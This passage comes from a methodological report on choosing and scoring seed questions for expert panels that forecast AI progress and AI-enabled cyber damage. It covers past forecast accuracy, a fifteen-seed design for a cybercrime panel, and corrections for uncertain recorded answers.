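The contest had no separate group of machine-learning researchers. Steinhardt thought the median researcher would probably have done even worse, because he had considered the MATH forecasts aggressive and believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. He was guessing at their informal opinions, since the researchers had not registered forecasts in advance.

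The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 made a direct comparison possible. Superforecasters and domain experts first forecast alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade each other. In 2023, Steinhardt compared their forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 with newer forecasts from Metaculus. A calibrated forecaster should see the result exceed their 95th percentile 5% of the time. Metaculus's forecasts implied these chances:

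| Forecaster | MATH above the 95th percentile | MMLU above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | No forecast for 2024 given |

The AI experts looked better than the superforecasters even though the distance between their median and 95th percentile was smaller. Steinhardt's own MATH forecast shows the difference between knowledge and forecasting skill unusually clearly. His median was 80.7% and the experts' was 80%, so they agreed about the most likely rate of progress. But his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%, which halved the chance of a miss. Steinhardt attributes this mainly to having practised calibration more. This is a single question that he assessed himself, using another forecast in place of the result, so it illustrates the difference but is weak evidence of its size.

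The actual results came later. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that the two groups had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
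| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This supports the first row of the table, but only weakly, because there were just four questions and all four outcomes reflected fast progress in language models. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters. If progress had stalled, the same opinions would have made the superforecasters look more knowledgeable.

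The experts had no such advantage across all 38 resolved questions, where the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations in accuracy. In climate technology they did worse than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Specialists can evidently be too hopeful about their own field, so a benchmark seed that favours AI researchers does not show how specialists in other rows will do.

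### Compute, prices and adoption

None of these results show whether specialists do better on training compute, token prices or adoption rates. Steinhardt's contest included two questions about computing, but his review left them out. Prediction platforms have asked about some related quantities, and forecast errors varied by category.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a tournament that offered prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, though that error could be due to chance. The computing questions concerned the price-performance of graphics chips and the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, so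 they are weak evidence about the compute behind language models. Prieto did not compare AI specialists with other forecasters in this tournament.

The 69 forecasts showed no overall bias because their errors cancelled out. Errors can cancel out in a calibration score too. Suppose an expert answers five benchmark seeds and five computing seeds. The true value falls between the expert's 50th and 95th percentiles on every benchmark seed, and between the 5th and 50th on every computing seed. The counts in the four bins are 0, 5, 5 and 0, which gives a respectable score of 0.55. Scored separately, each set of five would get only 0.046. Five seeds are too few for an accurate p-value, but the pattern is easy to see in a plot. If the target questions all depend on benchmarks, this expert's medians will probably be too low despite the good overall score.

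Similar differences appear in a survey of 421 people's forecasts about AI in 2025. Most of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in the field. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best score | 88% | 80.9% |
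| OSWorld (computer use), best score | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), best score | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were good for mathematics and poor for revenue, although the respondents knew something about AI in both cases. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The correct figure for that December was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, at the high end of the growth rates many respondents assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. A panel that needs to understand AI markets should therefore have seeds on revenue or prices as well as benchmarks.

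Better evidence may come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers questions on technology companies' valuations, hiring and large data centres. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the current lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

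### Measured seeds and unprecedented targets

The most serious objection to using AI facts as seeds is that they do not resemble the most important questions in risk assessment. A benchmark score or chip count is a measured quantity, usually with earlier values to extrapolate from, whereas many risk targets are probabilities of events that have never happened. In the 2022 tournament, for example, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

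Fifteen seeds about measured quantities cannot show which of those medians is better. Even a perfect record of comparable events would take a long time to distinguish them, because the higher estimate would look doubtful only after about a hundred such events had all failed to happen. If 100 independent events each had a 3% chance of happening, there would be a 5% chance that none happened, compared with 68% if each had a 0.38% chance.

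The tournament's short-term results don't settle the disagreement either. The correlations between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, which suggests that giving accurate participants more weight would not have moved the group's risk estimates consistently up or down. Accurate forecasters may still be better at judging long-term risk, but nobody knows the right answers yet.

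Good overall calibration can also hide errors where the stakes are high. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

The best reply to the objection is to break the risk into quantities that people can measure, and to ask the panel about those. Murray and colleagues do this for cyberattacks. In simplified form, their model is:

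annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 200 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI tools raised the number of attempts by half and doubled the chance of success, the expected damage would be $300 million a year. An expert who cannot sensibly judge the total may know a lot about one of the inputs.

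The organisers can also express the chance of success as a frequency by asking how many of 1,000 attempts would succeed. Experts can then give percentiles for a quantity, as they do for the seeds. Frequencies may also help with very small chances. Hanea and Nane report that experts sometimes give 0% as their 5th percentile for a small percentage, which would imply a 5% chance of a value below zero.

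Hanea and Nane describe a similar problem in an elicitation about a parasite that had begun to infect a new species of oyster. There were no data on this pairing, so the seeds concerned the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same oyster species. Criminals' use of AI in real attacks is also not well documented, but seeds could concern AI agents in security competitions and human criminals in real attacks, which are.

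Breaking the risk into inputs has limits, however, because errors in the inputs multiply. If each of the four inputs has a 90% range of a factor of three either way, and the errors are log-normal and independent, the range for the product is a factor of nine either way. If the same mistake affects all four inputs, the range could be as wide as a factor of 81 either way. Seed questions about single inputs would not show how the errors combine.

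A model can also leave out an important scenario. Murray and colleagues select representative combinations of attacker, target and method because they cannot model every one, and no seed can test whether they chose well. The organisers also cannot check the final estimate against experience, because there is little data on harm that AI has demonstrably caused. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks gives only an upper limit on how often they happen.

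The reply therefore works well for ransomware but badly for human extinction. A model of extinction would still need at least one input with no record, such as the chance that people could not regain control of a hostile AI system. An expert's performance on AI facts is weak evidence of how well they can estimate that number, even if the model's other inputs can be measured.

### Fifteen seeds for a panel on cyberattacks

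Suppose a panel has to estimate the damage that criminal groups using AI will cause next year, and its target questions are the four inputs above. Fifteen seeds meet Hanea and Nane's minimum for a panel of this size. The organisers could divide them like this.

| Category | Seeds | Share | What the questions ask | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity records | 6 | 40% | Active ransomware groups; victims per group; successful phishing tests per 1,000 emails; days from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first attack; share of victims who pay; median loss | The targets are about attackers and victims |
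| Benchmark scores | 5 | 33% | Best Cybench score in 2025; one agent's score on another security test; best SWE-bench Verified score in 2025; gap between two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3; resistance to altered images in 2022 | The chance of success depends on what AI agents can do and how well safeguards hold |
| Inference prices | 2 | 13% | Cost of GPT-5.2's FrontierMath run at a fixed token price; lowest price of GPT-4's level of performance in 2025 | Cheaper models allow more attempts |
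| Release dates | 1 | 7% | Days from GPT-4's launch to open access for existing paying customers | Criminals need access before they can automate attacks |
| Adoption | 1 | 7% | Growth in the share of US firms using AI during 2026 | Nobody publishes a reliable rate for criminals, so this is the nearest measured quantity |
| Training compute, chips and data centres | 0 | 0% | None | Criminals use finished models, so these facts have little bearing on next year's damage |

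The six questions from cybersecurity records are domain seeds, and the nine AI facts are adjacent seeds. The organisers should take the domain seeds from annual reports due shortly after the panel meets, so that the experts' answers count as predictions. If the organisers can find more unpublished figures on cybercrime, they should use them to replace the release and adoption seeds first.

AI facts should still make up a large share of the seeds because specialists in a type of harm may misjudge what AI adds to it. Epoch AI mentions a study in which both biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much AI models would help people with biological tasks. A security specialist could make the same mistake about hacking, and seeds taken only from records of human attackers would not reveal the error.

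The Cybench question needs careful wording. When they explained their forecasts for 2025, many respondents argued that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test, which would attract scrutiny. Their forecasts thus combined an opinion about capability with one about publicity. The organisers can remove the second part by telling the panel that companies continued to publish Cybench scores during the year:

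| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | At the start of 2025, the best published score on a set of professional cybersecurity competition tasks was 35%, with the AI model working through each task without hints. Companies continued to publish scores. What was the best by the end of the year? |
| Recorded answer | 82 |
| Quantity and unit | Share of tasks solved, in per cent |
| Exact model or population | Any AI model on Cybench, in the test's unguided setting |
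| Who measured it | The developer that published the score |
| Source page | Epoch AI's review of the 2025 forecasts |
| Vintage | The page as it stood on the day the organiser saved it |
| Tie-break rule | Use the survey's published resolution; ignore scores reported after it |
| Answer uncertainty | None for the survey's resolution |

The vintage matters because Epoch AI changed another result on the same page, the OSWorld score, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication.

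The five benchmark seeds come from several years and include two where scores did not exceed the forecasts, SWE-bench Verified and the test with altered images. Five scores from the areas that improved fastest in a single year would mostly reward people who expect rapid progress. The mixture also prevents an expert from doing well with a simple rule such as "always guess high".

If few panel members understand both AI and cybercrime, the organisers could split the panel. Security specialists would estimate the number of groups, their attempts and the damage, and AI evaluators would estimate how much a given model raises the chance of success. Each subpanel would need its own full set of seeds, because six or nine questions would be too few for a dependable calibration score.

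### A pilot check with outsiders

The dry run can also test whether a category draws on the intended expertise. Besides the two specialists who check the wording, the organisers would recruit perhaps five more specialists for each main category and five outsiders who are careful estimators from another field. None of these recruits would sit on the panel. Everyone would answer the category's seeds without looking anything up and explain each answer in a sentence. If the outsiders do better than the specialists, the category is probably testing something other than the specialists' knowledge.

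The organisers should compare medians and ranges separately. For each question, they take the middle value of each group's medians and check which is closer to the recorded answer, measuring closeness by ratio for quantities that grow quickly. They also count how many recorded answers fall inside each group's ranges. If the specialists' medians are closer but their ranges contain the answer less often, the seeds test knowledge, and the specialists need practice at stating uncertainty. If the outsiders' medians are closer, the problem is something other than how the specialists state uncertainty.

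With only five seeds, luck can easily decide the comparison. If the two groups are equally good and the questions are independent, the outsiders still have a 19% chance of being closer on at least four. Such a result is a reason to read the explanations before deciding whether to discard the category.

The explanations should show which of several causes applies. If the outsiders remembered a headline, the seeds test recall, and the organisers should replace them with questions about intervals, ratios or less famous figures. If the outsiders extended a trend, the seeds may be too easy to extrapolate. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, which assumed no change and a continuation of the current trend, respectively. The organisers can run both algorithms on their own seeds with very little effort.

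The specialists may also have reasoned from real knowledge of the field but been too optimistic, as the climate experts were about hydrogen. In that case the organisers should keep the seeds, because they reveal a bias that could also affect the answers to the target questions.

AI forecasting systems would be cheap to use as outsiders, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. They are unsuitable for this check when the seeds are resolved facts, because their training data may contain the answers. They could take part if the seeds concern figures not yet published.

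## Scoring experts when the recorded answer is uncertain

Many seed records in earlier sections give a 90% range as well as a recorded answer. The Classical Model does not use that range. It places the recorded answer in one of an expert's four bins, so an error in the recorded answer can look like an error by the expert.

### Why good experts look overconfident

Suppose an expert's median misses the true value by a random error with standard deviation σ. The expert knows this and gives a 90% range that extends 1.645σ to each side. The recorded answer has an error of its own, with standard deviation τ. If the two errors are normally distributed and independent, the gap between the median and the recorded answer has standard deviation √(σ² + τ²). The expert's range then contains the recorded answer with probability

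2Φ(1.645σ / √(σ² + τ²)) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The result is 90% when τ is zero and falls as τ grows.

For quantities such as training compute, σ and τ should be in logarithms, because the errors are factors. If an expert knows a model's compute to within a factor of 3 with 90% confidence, 1.645σ is ln 3, or 1.10. For an estimate that is good only to within a factor of 10, which Epoch AI labels "Likely", 1.645τ is ln 10, or 2.30. The probability is then

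2Φ(1.645 × 1.10 / √(1.10² + 2.30²)) − 1 = 2Φ(0.71) − 1 = 0.52

The expert's 90% ranges would contain only about 52% of the recorded answers, even though the expert judged the uncertainty perfectly. The next table gives the results for other levels of answer uncertainty.

| 90% range of the recorded answer | Recorded answers inside the ranges of an expert who is right to within a factor of 3 |
|---|---|
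| Exact | 90% |
| Within a factor of 1.3 | 89% |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 88% |
| Within a factor of 2 | 84% |
| Within a factor of 3 | 76% |
| Within a factor of 5 | 65% |
| Within a factor of 10 | 52% |
| Within a factor of 31 | 38% |

Adding more seeds of the same quality makes the problem worse. If the recorded answers are accurate to within a factor of 10, about 24% of them should fall in each of the expert's two outer bins and 26% in each of the two middle bins. With exactly those shares, the expert's calibration score would be about 0.03 for ten seeds and 0.0003 for twenty.

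Uncertainty in the recorded answer hurts the scores of the most knowledgeable experts most, because they give the narrowest ranges. An engineer who worked on a model might know its compute to within 10%. If the recorded answer is accurate to within 30%, the engineer's 90% range has a 43% chance of containing it.

The formula changes if the expert reasons from the same evidence as the estimator. Someone who has read the leaked hardware details behind Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 will give a similar number, whether or not the leak was accurate. If the two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the gap becomes √(σ² + τ² − 2ρστ). Suppose the expert and the estimator are each within a factor of 3 of the true value 90% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The expert's 90% ranges then contain 99% of the recorded answers. If the errors were independent, they would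 contain only 76%, and a well-calibrated expert would look overconfident. An overconfident expert with the same knowledge might give ranges half as wide on the logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.7 each way. With the correlation of 0.8, those ranges would contain 81% of the recorded answers but only 59% of the true values, so shared evidence can hide overconfidence.

Weather forecasters have the same problem when they check forecasts against imperfect instruments. In *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002) studied ensemble forecasts, which are many runs of a model from slightly different starting conditions. With 51 runs and the right amount of spread, an observation should fall outside the range of all the runs only 3.8% of the time. They first simulated a simple chaotic system, so they knew its true state.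 When they added noise to the observations, far too many fell outside the range of a perfect ensemble, much as if the observations were exact and the ensemble had too little spread.

Saetra and colleagues then checked real three-day forecasts of ocean waves against buoy readings. More than 25% of the readings fell below or above every forecast run. When they added the buoys' estimated error to the forecasts, the share fell to less than 10%. If their estimate of that error was right, most of the apparent overconfidence came from errors in the buoy readings.

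### How wrong answers change scores and weights

With ten seeds, a calibrated expert can go from the best possible calibration score to a poor one because of two wrong answers.

| Recorded answers in the four bins | What the errors did | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | Nothing | 0.83 |
| 1, 5, 3, 1 | Moved one answer across the median | 0.71 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | Moved one answer into the upper tail | 0.31 |
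| 1, 3, 3, 3 | Moved two answers into the upper tail | 0.06 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | Moved three answers into the upper tail | 0.006 |

An error that moves the recorded answer into a tail changes the score much more than one that moves it across the median, because each tail should hold only 5% of the answers and each middle bin should hold 45%. Errors can also raise a score. An expert whose four bins hold 2, 3, 3 and 2 answers scores 0.10, but scores 0.31 if an error moves one answer from the low tail into the expert's range. For a calibrated expert, though, far more answers start inside the range than outside it, so independent errors push more answers out than in.

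An error in a recorded answer can change the experts' weights. Two experts with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 and equal information scores should each get half the weight. If an error moves one answer into the upper tail for only one of them, that expert's share drops to 27%. If two answers move this way, it drops to 7%. Weights in real studies can also be sensitive to modest changes. When Calleo recalculated 45 published studies as if their seeds contained 20% less information, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 29% of the studies.

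Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* that the calibration score depends only on which bin contains the answer, not on its position within the bin. A 2% error in the recorded answer can therefore change the score if it moves the answer into another bin, while a 50% error that leaves the answer in the same bin has no effect.

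A measure that used the answer's exact position would react less abruptly, but switching to one is not an easy solution. Rongen and colleagues compared four such measures with the usual score on 49 studies. The Anderson-Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, behaved much like the usual score. Two others were less sensitive to the tails, where overconfidence shows, and the fourth missed important biases. All four also require an assumption about the shape of an expert's distribution between the stated percentiles. When the researchers removed some percentiles from real answers, neither of the two shapes they tested predicted the missing values well.

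A wrong recorded answer can also distort the information scores, because the intrinsic range has to include it. If the organisers use the wrong unit and record an answer a thousand times too high, the range for that question becomes very wide. Cooke notes that a wide range makes all experts look informative and hides the differences between them.

Errors that several recorded answers share are the hardest to detect. If a research group assumed too high a utilization for every training run, all its compute estimates would be too high, and every expert would seem to guess low. Calleo describes the same difficulty with seed questions that share a driver. Telling whether the experts are biased or the recorded answers are all off in the same direction requires outside evidence, such as a developer's own figure for one of the models.

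### Six remedies

The organisers can deal with uncertain answers before the panel meets, when they calculate the scores, or afterwards by testing how much the results depend on those answers.

| Remedy | What the organisers do | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the vintage | Choose and save one version of each figure before the panel meets | A few minutes per seed |
| Drop uncertain seeds | Compare each answer's range with the ranges that experts are likely to give, and remove seeds that fail | Spare questions, and ranges from the dry run |
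| Add the answer's error to the expert's distribution | Widen each expert's percentiles for that seed, then put the recorded answer in a bin | A short calculation per expert and seed |
| Split the count | Divide each seed among the four bins according to the probability that the true value lies in each | A short calculation per expert and seed |
| Draw answers repeatedly | Pick a possible true value for every seed, calculate the weights, and repeat 1,000 times | A small program |
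| Leave out one seed at a time | Recalculate the weights without each seed in turn | One extra calculation per seed |

### Choosing the vintage and dropping seeds

Economists who check forecasts of economic growth have long had to choose which published version, or vintage, of the data to use. The United States publishes its first estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after the quarter ends, updates it in each of the next two months, and can revise it again for years. The first estimate comes sooner and uses the definitions that forecasters had in mind. The revised figure draws on more complete data but may measure something different. In 2013, for example, the United States began to count research and development as investment, which raised GDP for past years too. Archives keep the old vintages, so economists can check a forecast against both figures.

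They also distinguish two reasons for a revision. If the first figure contained random noise, the coverage formula applies, and good forecasters look overconfident when economists check their forecasts against that figure. If the first figure was the best possible estimate from the data available at the time, the revision reflects news that the forecasters probably lacked too. The first figure then tends to be closer to their medians than the final one, which can make overconfident forecasters look better than they are. An early benchmark score based on wrong reference answers is more like the first case, because it contains an error that a correction can remove. An early compute estimate that carefully uses all the public evidence is more like the second.

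The organisers should choose a vintage before they see the panel's answers. Otherwise they could pick the one that favours a particular expert, even without meaning to. Ramon warns of a similar danger in checking seasonal weather forecasts, where an arbitrary choice between sets of observations introduces its own error.

Specifying which version of the source to use makes the recorded answer definite, but that answer may still be wrong. Asking experts what the source reported avoids this problem, but they then need much wider ranges to allow for the source's error. Suppose an expert knows a model's compute to within a factor of 3, and the source's independent estimate is good to within a factor of 10. The expert's range for the reported figure should extend about a factor of 13 each way. An expert who gives a factor of 3, thinking the question is about the true value, will look overconfident.

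Some answers are too uncertain to use in a question about the true value. A workable rule is to keep a seed only if its answer range is at most half as wide as the narrowest range a competent expert would plausibly give. Under this rule, the expert's 90% range contains the recorded answer at least 86% of the time. For quantities that vary by factors, the organisers should compare the widths in logarithms. The two specialists in the dry run can supply the plausible ranges, so the organisers can apply the rule before the panel meets.

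If the narrower of the specialists' ranges is a factor of 3 each way, the recorded answer must be accurate to within a factor of about 1.7. Llama 3.1 405B easily qualifies because its training compute is known to within about 30%, but Grok 4's is known only to within a factor of 3, which is too uncertain. Inflection-2's is known to within a factor of 2, so it qualifies if the specialists' ranges are at least a factor of 4 each way, which is plausible for a less famous model.

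Dropping seeds leaves questions mostly about open models and listed companies, which publish the most, while the target questions may concern closed models and private companies. The rule also does not protect an insider whose range is much narrower than the specialists'. The organisers can ask after each seed whether anyone has inside knowledge, just as they ask whether anyone has seen the answer.

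### Adding the answer's error to the expert's distribution

If an answer is uncertain but still usable, the fairest correction is to widen the expert's range by the answer's error. The expert described the true value, but the organisers have only the true value plus an error, so they should compare the recorded answer with a prediction of that sum. Let h be the distance from the expert's median to the end of the 90% range, and a the corresponding distance for the recorded answer, both in logarithms if the errors are factors. The widened distance is

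h′ = √(h² + a²)

If the expert's range is a factor of 3 each way and the recorded answer's range is a factor of 2, the widened range is a factor of 3.7. If the expert's range is lopsided, an analyst can draw values from the expert's distribution, add a random error to each, and calculate the new percentiles. The information score should still use the original percentiles, because the expert is not responsible for the error in the answer.

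The 2018 paper *Properization* supports this approach. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The paper shows that an earlier correction for observation error was not proper, and that adding the error to the forecast before scoring makes it proper if the error is independent and its distribution is known. In their simulation, Saetra and colleagues found that the same step completely removed the false appearance of overconfidence.

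The correction can also hide part of a real fault. Saetra and colleagues applied it to an ensemble with too little spread, using observations that had no error, and the number of misses fell. The same happens if an organiser overstates an answer's uncertainty, or if the expert and the estimator used the same evidence.

A seed question with a very uncertain answer provides little information about an expert, even when the scoring correctly allows for the uncertainty. Suppose two experts each know a quantity to within a factor of 3, but one gives that range and the other is overconfident and gives a factor of 1.5. With exact answers, their ranges contain the answer 90% and 46% of the time, respectively, so the difference soon shows over a set of seeds. With answers good to within a factor of 10, their ranges, widened to allow for this, contain the answer 90% and 87% of the time. Such a seed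 does no harm, but it takes up the panel's time and adds almost no information, which is another reason to drop it.

Weather researchers have also corrected the score instead of the forecast. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, showed that ordinary proper scores reward good forecasts of the observation, not of the truth. They can therefore favour a forecaster whose forecasts of the truth are worse. Ferro's corrected scores equal, on average, the scores that the forecaster would have earned against the truth. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation s, the corrected logarithmic score of an observation y is

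ln s + ((y − μ)² − τ²) / (2s²) + ½ ln 2π

Lower scores are better. Noise adds τ² to the squared error on average, so the formula subtracts it.

*Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (Bessac and Naveau, 2021) instead averages the score over the values that the truth could have, given the observation. In a test on hourly wind speeds at a Wisconsin station in January 2012, the average logarithmic score was 1.97 without the correction and 1.81 with it, compared with 1.76 for a forecast checked against the true wind in the paper's statistical model. The correction also reduced the standard deviation of individual scores from 1.52 to 1.15.

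Neither correction fits the Classical Model directly. Both adjust the score of each forecast and then take an average, whereas the Classical Model's calibration score is a p-value calculated from all the bins together. Bessac and Naveau's method also requires knowing how the true values vary. For wind, they could get this from a model fitted to earlier data, but an organiser has no such data for the training compute of closed models.

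### Splitting a seed among the bins

Splitting a count between bins looks like a natural compromise. If there is a 70% chance that the true value lies above an expert's 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it lies just below, the organisers add 0.7 to the fourth bin and 0.3 to the third. They do this for every seed and calculate the score from the totals.

The method has a serious flaw because it counts the answer's error twice. The recorded answer already differs from the true value by one error, and spreading the count around the recorded answer adds another of the same size. On average, the share of the count inside the expert's 90% range is

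2Φ(1.645σ / √(σ² + 2τ²)) − 1

If an expert is right to within a factor of 3 and the recorded answers are accurate to within a factor of 10, this figure is 40%. It would have been 52% if the organisers had done nothing.

Research on weather forecasting has found similar results. Candille and Talagrand (2008), in *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems*, compared adding the observational error to the forecast with treating each observation as a probability distribution, which resembles splitting a count. In their simulations, adding the error to the forecast gave the same reliability (agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies) as using exact observations. Treating each observation as a distribution made reliability look worse than ignoring the error did.

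An organiser could avoid counting the error twice by also using what was known about the quantity before the estimate, but that knowledge would most obviously come from the experts, and it would be circular to score them against a probable true value based on their own answers. The split totals are also not whole counts, so the p-value loses its usual meaning. There is little reason to use this method when adding the error is just as easy.

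### Testing how much the weights depend on the answers

The organisers can estimate how far the weights could change by repeatedly drawing possible values for the seeds. In each round, they draw one value for every seed, score all experts against the same values, choose the cut-off again and calculate the weights. After 1,000 rounds, they report each expert's median weight and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. When seeds share a source of error, as the compute estimates for GPT-4 and Inflection-2.5 do, a round that draws a high value for one should usually draw a high value for the other.

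The organisers should report the combined answers to the target questions in the same way, since a large change in the weights may hardly change the combined answers. In simulations of seeds with a shared driver, Calleo found that corrected calibration scores were fairer to individual experts, but the combined answers to new questions were no better and sometimes slightly worse. The uncorrected scores were too low for everyone, but they still gave the least weight to the experts who were really miscalibrated. Errors in recorded answers may have a similarly small effect on the combined answers, and the repeated draws would show whether they do.

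The draws test how sensitive the scores are to error in the recorded answers, but they do not correct for that error. They are centred on the recorded answers, which already contain the error, so they add it a second time, as splitting does. The average score over 1,000 rounds is therefore usually too low for a good expert, and the organisers should not use it in place of the original score.

Leaving out one seed at a time is simpler and needs no estimate of the answer uncertainty. If the highest-weighted expert changes when a question is left out, the organisers should recheck that question's record. The highest possible score changes with the number of seeds, from 0.83 with ten to 0.73 with nine, so nine-seed scores are directly comparable only with each other. To compare them with a ten-seed score, Hanea and Nane advise keeping each expert's shares unchanged and using the smaller number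 of seeds in the formula.

This test can miss an error that affects several seeds. If five answers come from a benchmark with faulty questions, removing one leaves the other four in place. The organisers should therefore leave out all the seeds from one source at once, as well as each seed separately. Calleo similarly recommends keeping related seeds together when researchers split a set for testing.

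### An example with two experts

Suppose two experts answer ten seeds. Nine of the seeds have firm answers, and on those both experts have counts of 1, 4, 3 and 1. The tenth is about a model's training compute, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The recorded answer is 20, with a 90% range of 10 to 40. Expert A's percentiles are 4, 8 and 16, and Expert B's are 5, 15 and 45.

If the organisers treat 20 as exact, it falls in A's upper tail and in B's third bin. A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.83. With equal information scores and no cut-off, A gets 27% of the weight.

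For repeated draws, the organisers treat the true value as log-normal around 20. Only the tenth seed varies, so they can calculate the results directly.

| Value drawn | Chance (rounded) | A's score | B's score | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | 1% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 8 to 15 | 23% | 0.83 | 0.71 | 54% |
| 15 to 16 | 5% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 50% |
| 16 to 45 | 67% | 0.31 | 0.83 | 27% |
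| Above 45 | 3% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 50% |

In two thirds of the draws, A's weight stays at 27%, and in the rest it is at least 50%. One uncertain answer therefore determines whether B counts almost three times as much as A or the two count about equally.

Adding the answer's error to each expert's range gives a single result. A's range and the answer's each extend a factor of 2 either way, so A's widened range extends a factor of 2.7 either way, from 3.0 to 21.3, and now contains the recorded answer. B's widened range, from 4.1 to 55, also contains it. Both experts score 0.83, so each gets half the weight.

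The second result is fairer to A if A's error and the answer's error are independent, because the two stated uncertainties are large enough to explain the gap between A's median of 8 and the recorded 20. But the result still depends on a sharp boundary, since a recorded answer of 22 would have stayed in A's upper tail and left A's weight at 27%. The organisers should therefore report the repeated draws next to the corrected weights.

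### Revisions that arrive after scoring

A source may revise a figure after the organisers have calculated the weights. The organisers need a rule for this before the panel meets, because once they have the weights they will know which experts a revision would help. The rule should depend on why the figure changed and by how much, not on how the change affects the weights.

| What happened | What the organisers do |
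|---|---|
| The question asks what a source reported on a given date | Keep the answer and the scores |
| The new figure is inside the 90% range in the seed record | Keep the scores and note the new figure |
| The new figure is outside that range and measures the same thing | Rescore every expert with the new figure, and publish both sets of weights and combined answers |
| The source changed its definition | Keep the old figure if it still measures what the question asked; otherwise drop the seed for everyone |
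| The source withdrew the figure without replacing it | Drop the seed for everyone |
| The organisers copied the figure wrongly | Correct it and rescore, whatever the size of the error |

Under this rule, METR's revision of GPT-5's time horizon would not have changed the scores, because the new estimate was inside the original interval. The correction of FrontierMath would have required rescoring answers to a question about GPT-5.5's real ability on Tier 4, because the new score was far above the old range.

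The organisers should check all the seeds for revisions on one date, shortly before they publish the results. If they acted only on revisions reported to them, experts with low weights would have the most reason to look for revisions that improved their scores. Someone who has not seen the experts' answers should do the checking. After publication, the organisers should change the weights only to correct their own copying errors. They should add later revisions to the seed records so that the next panel starts with better answers.
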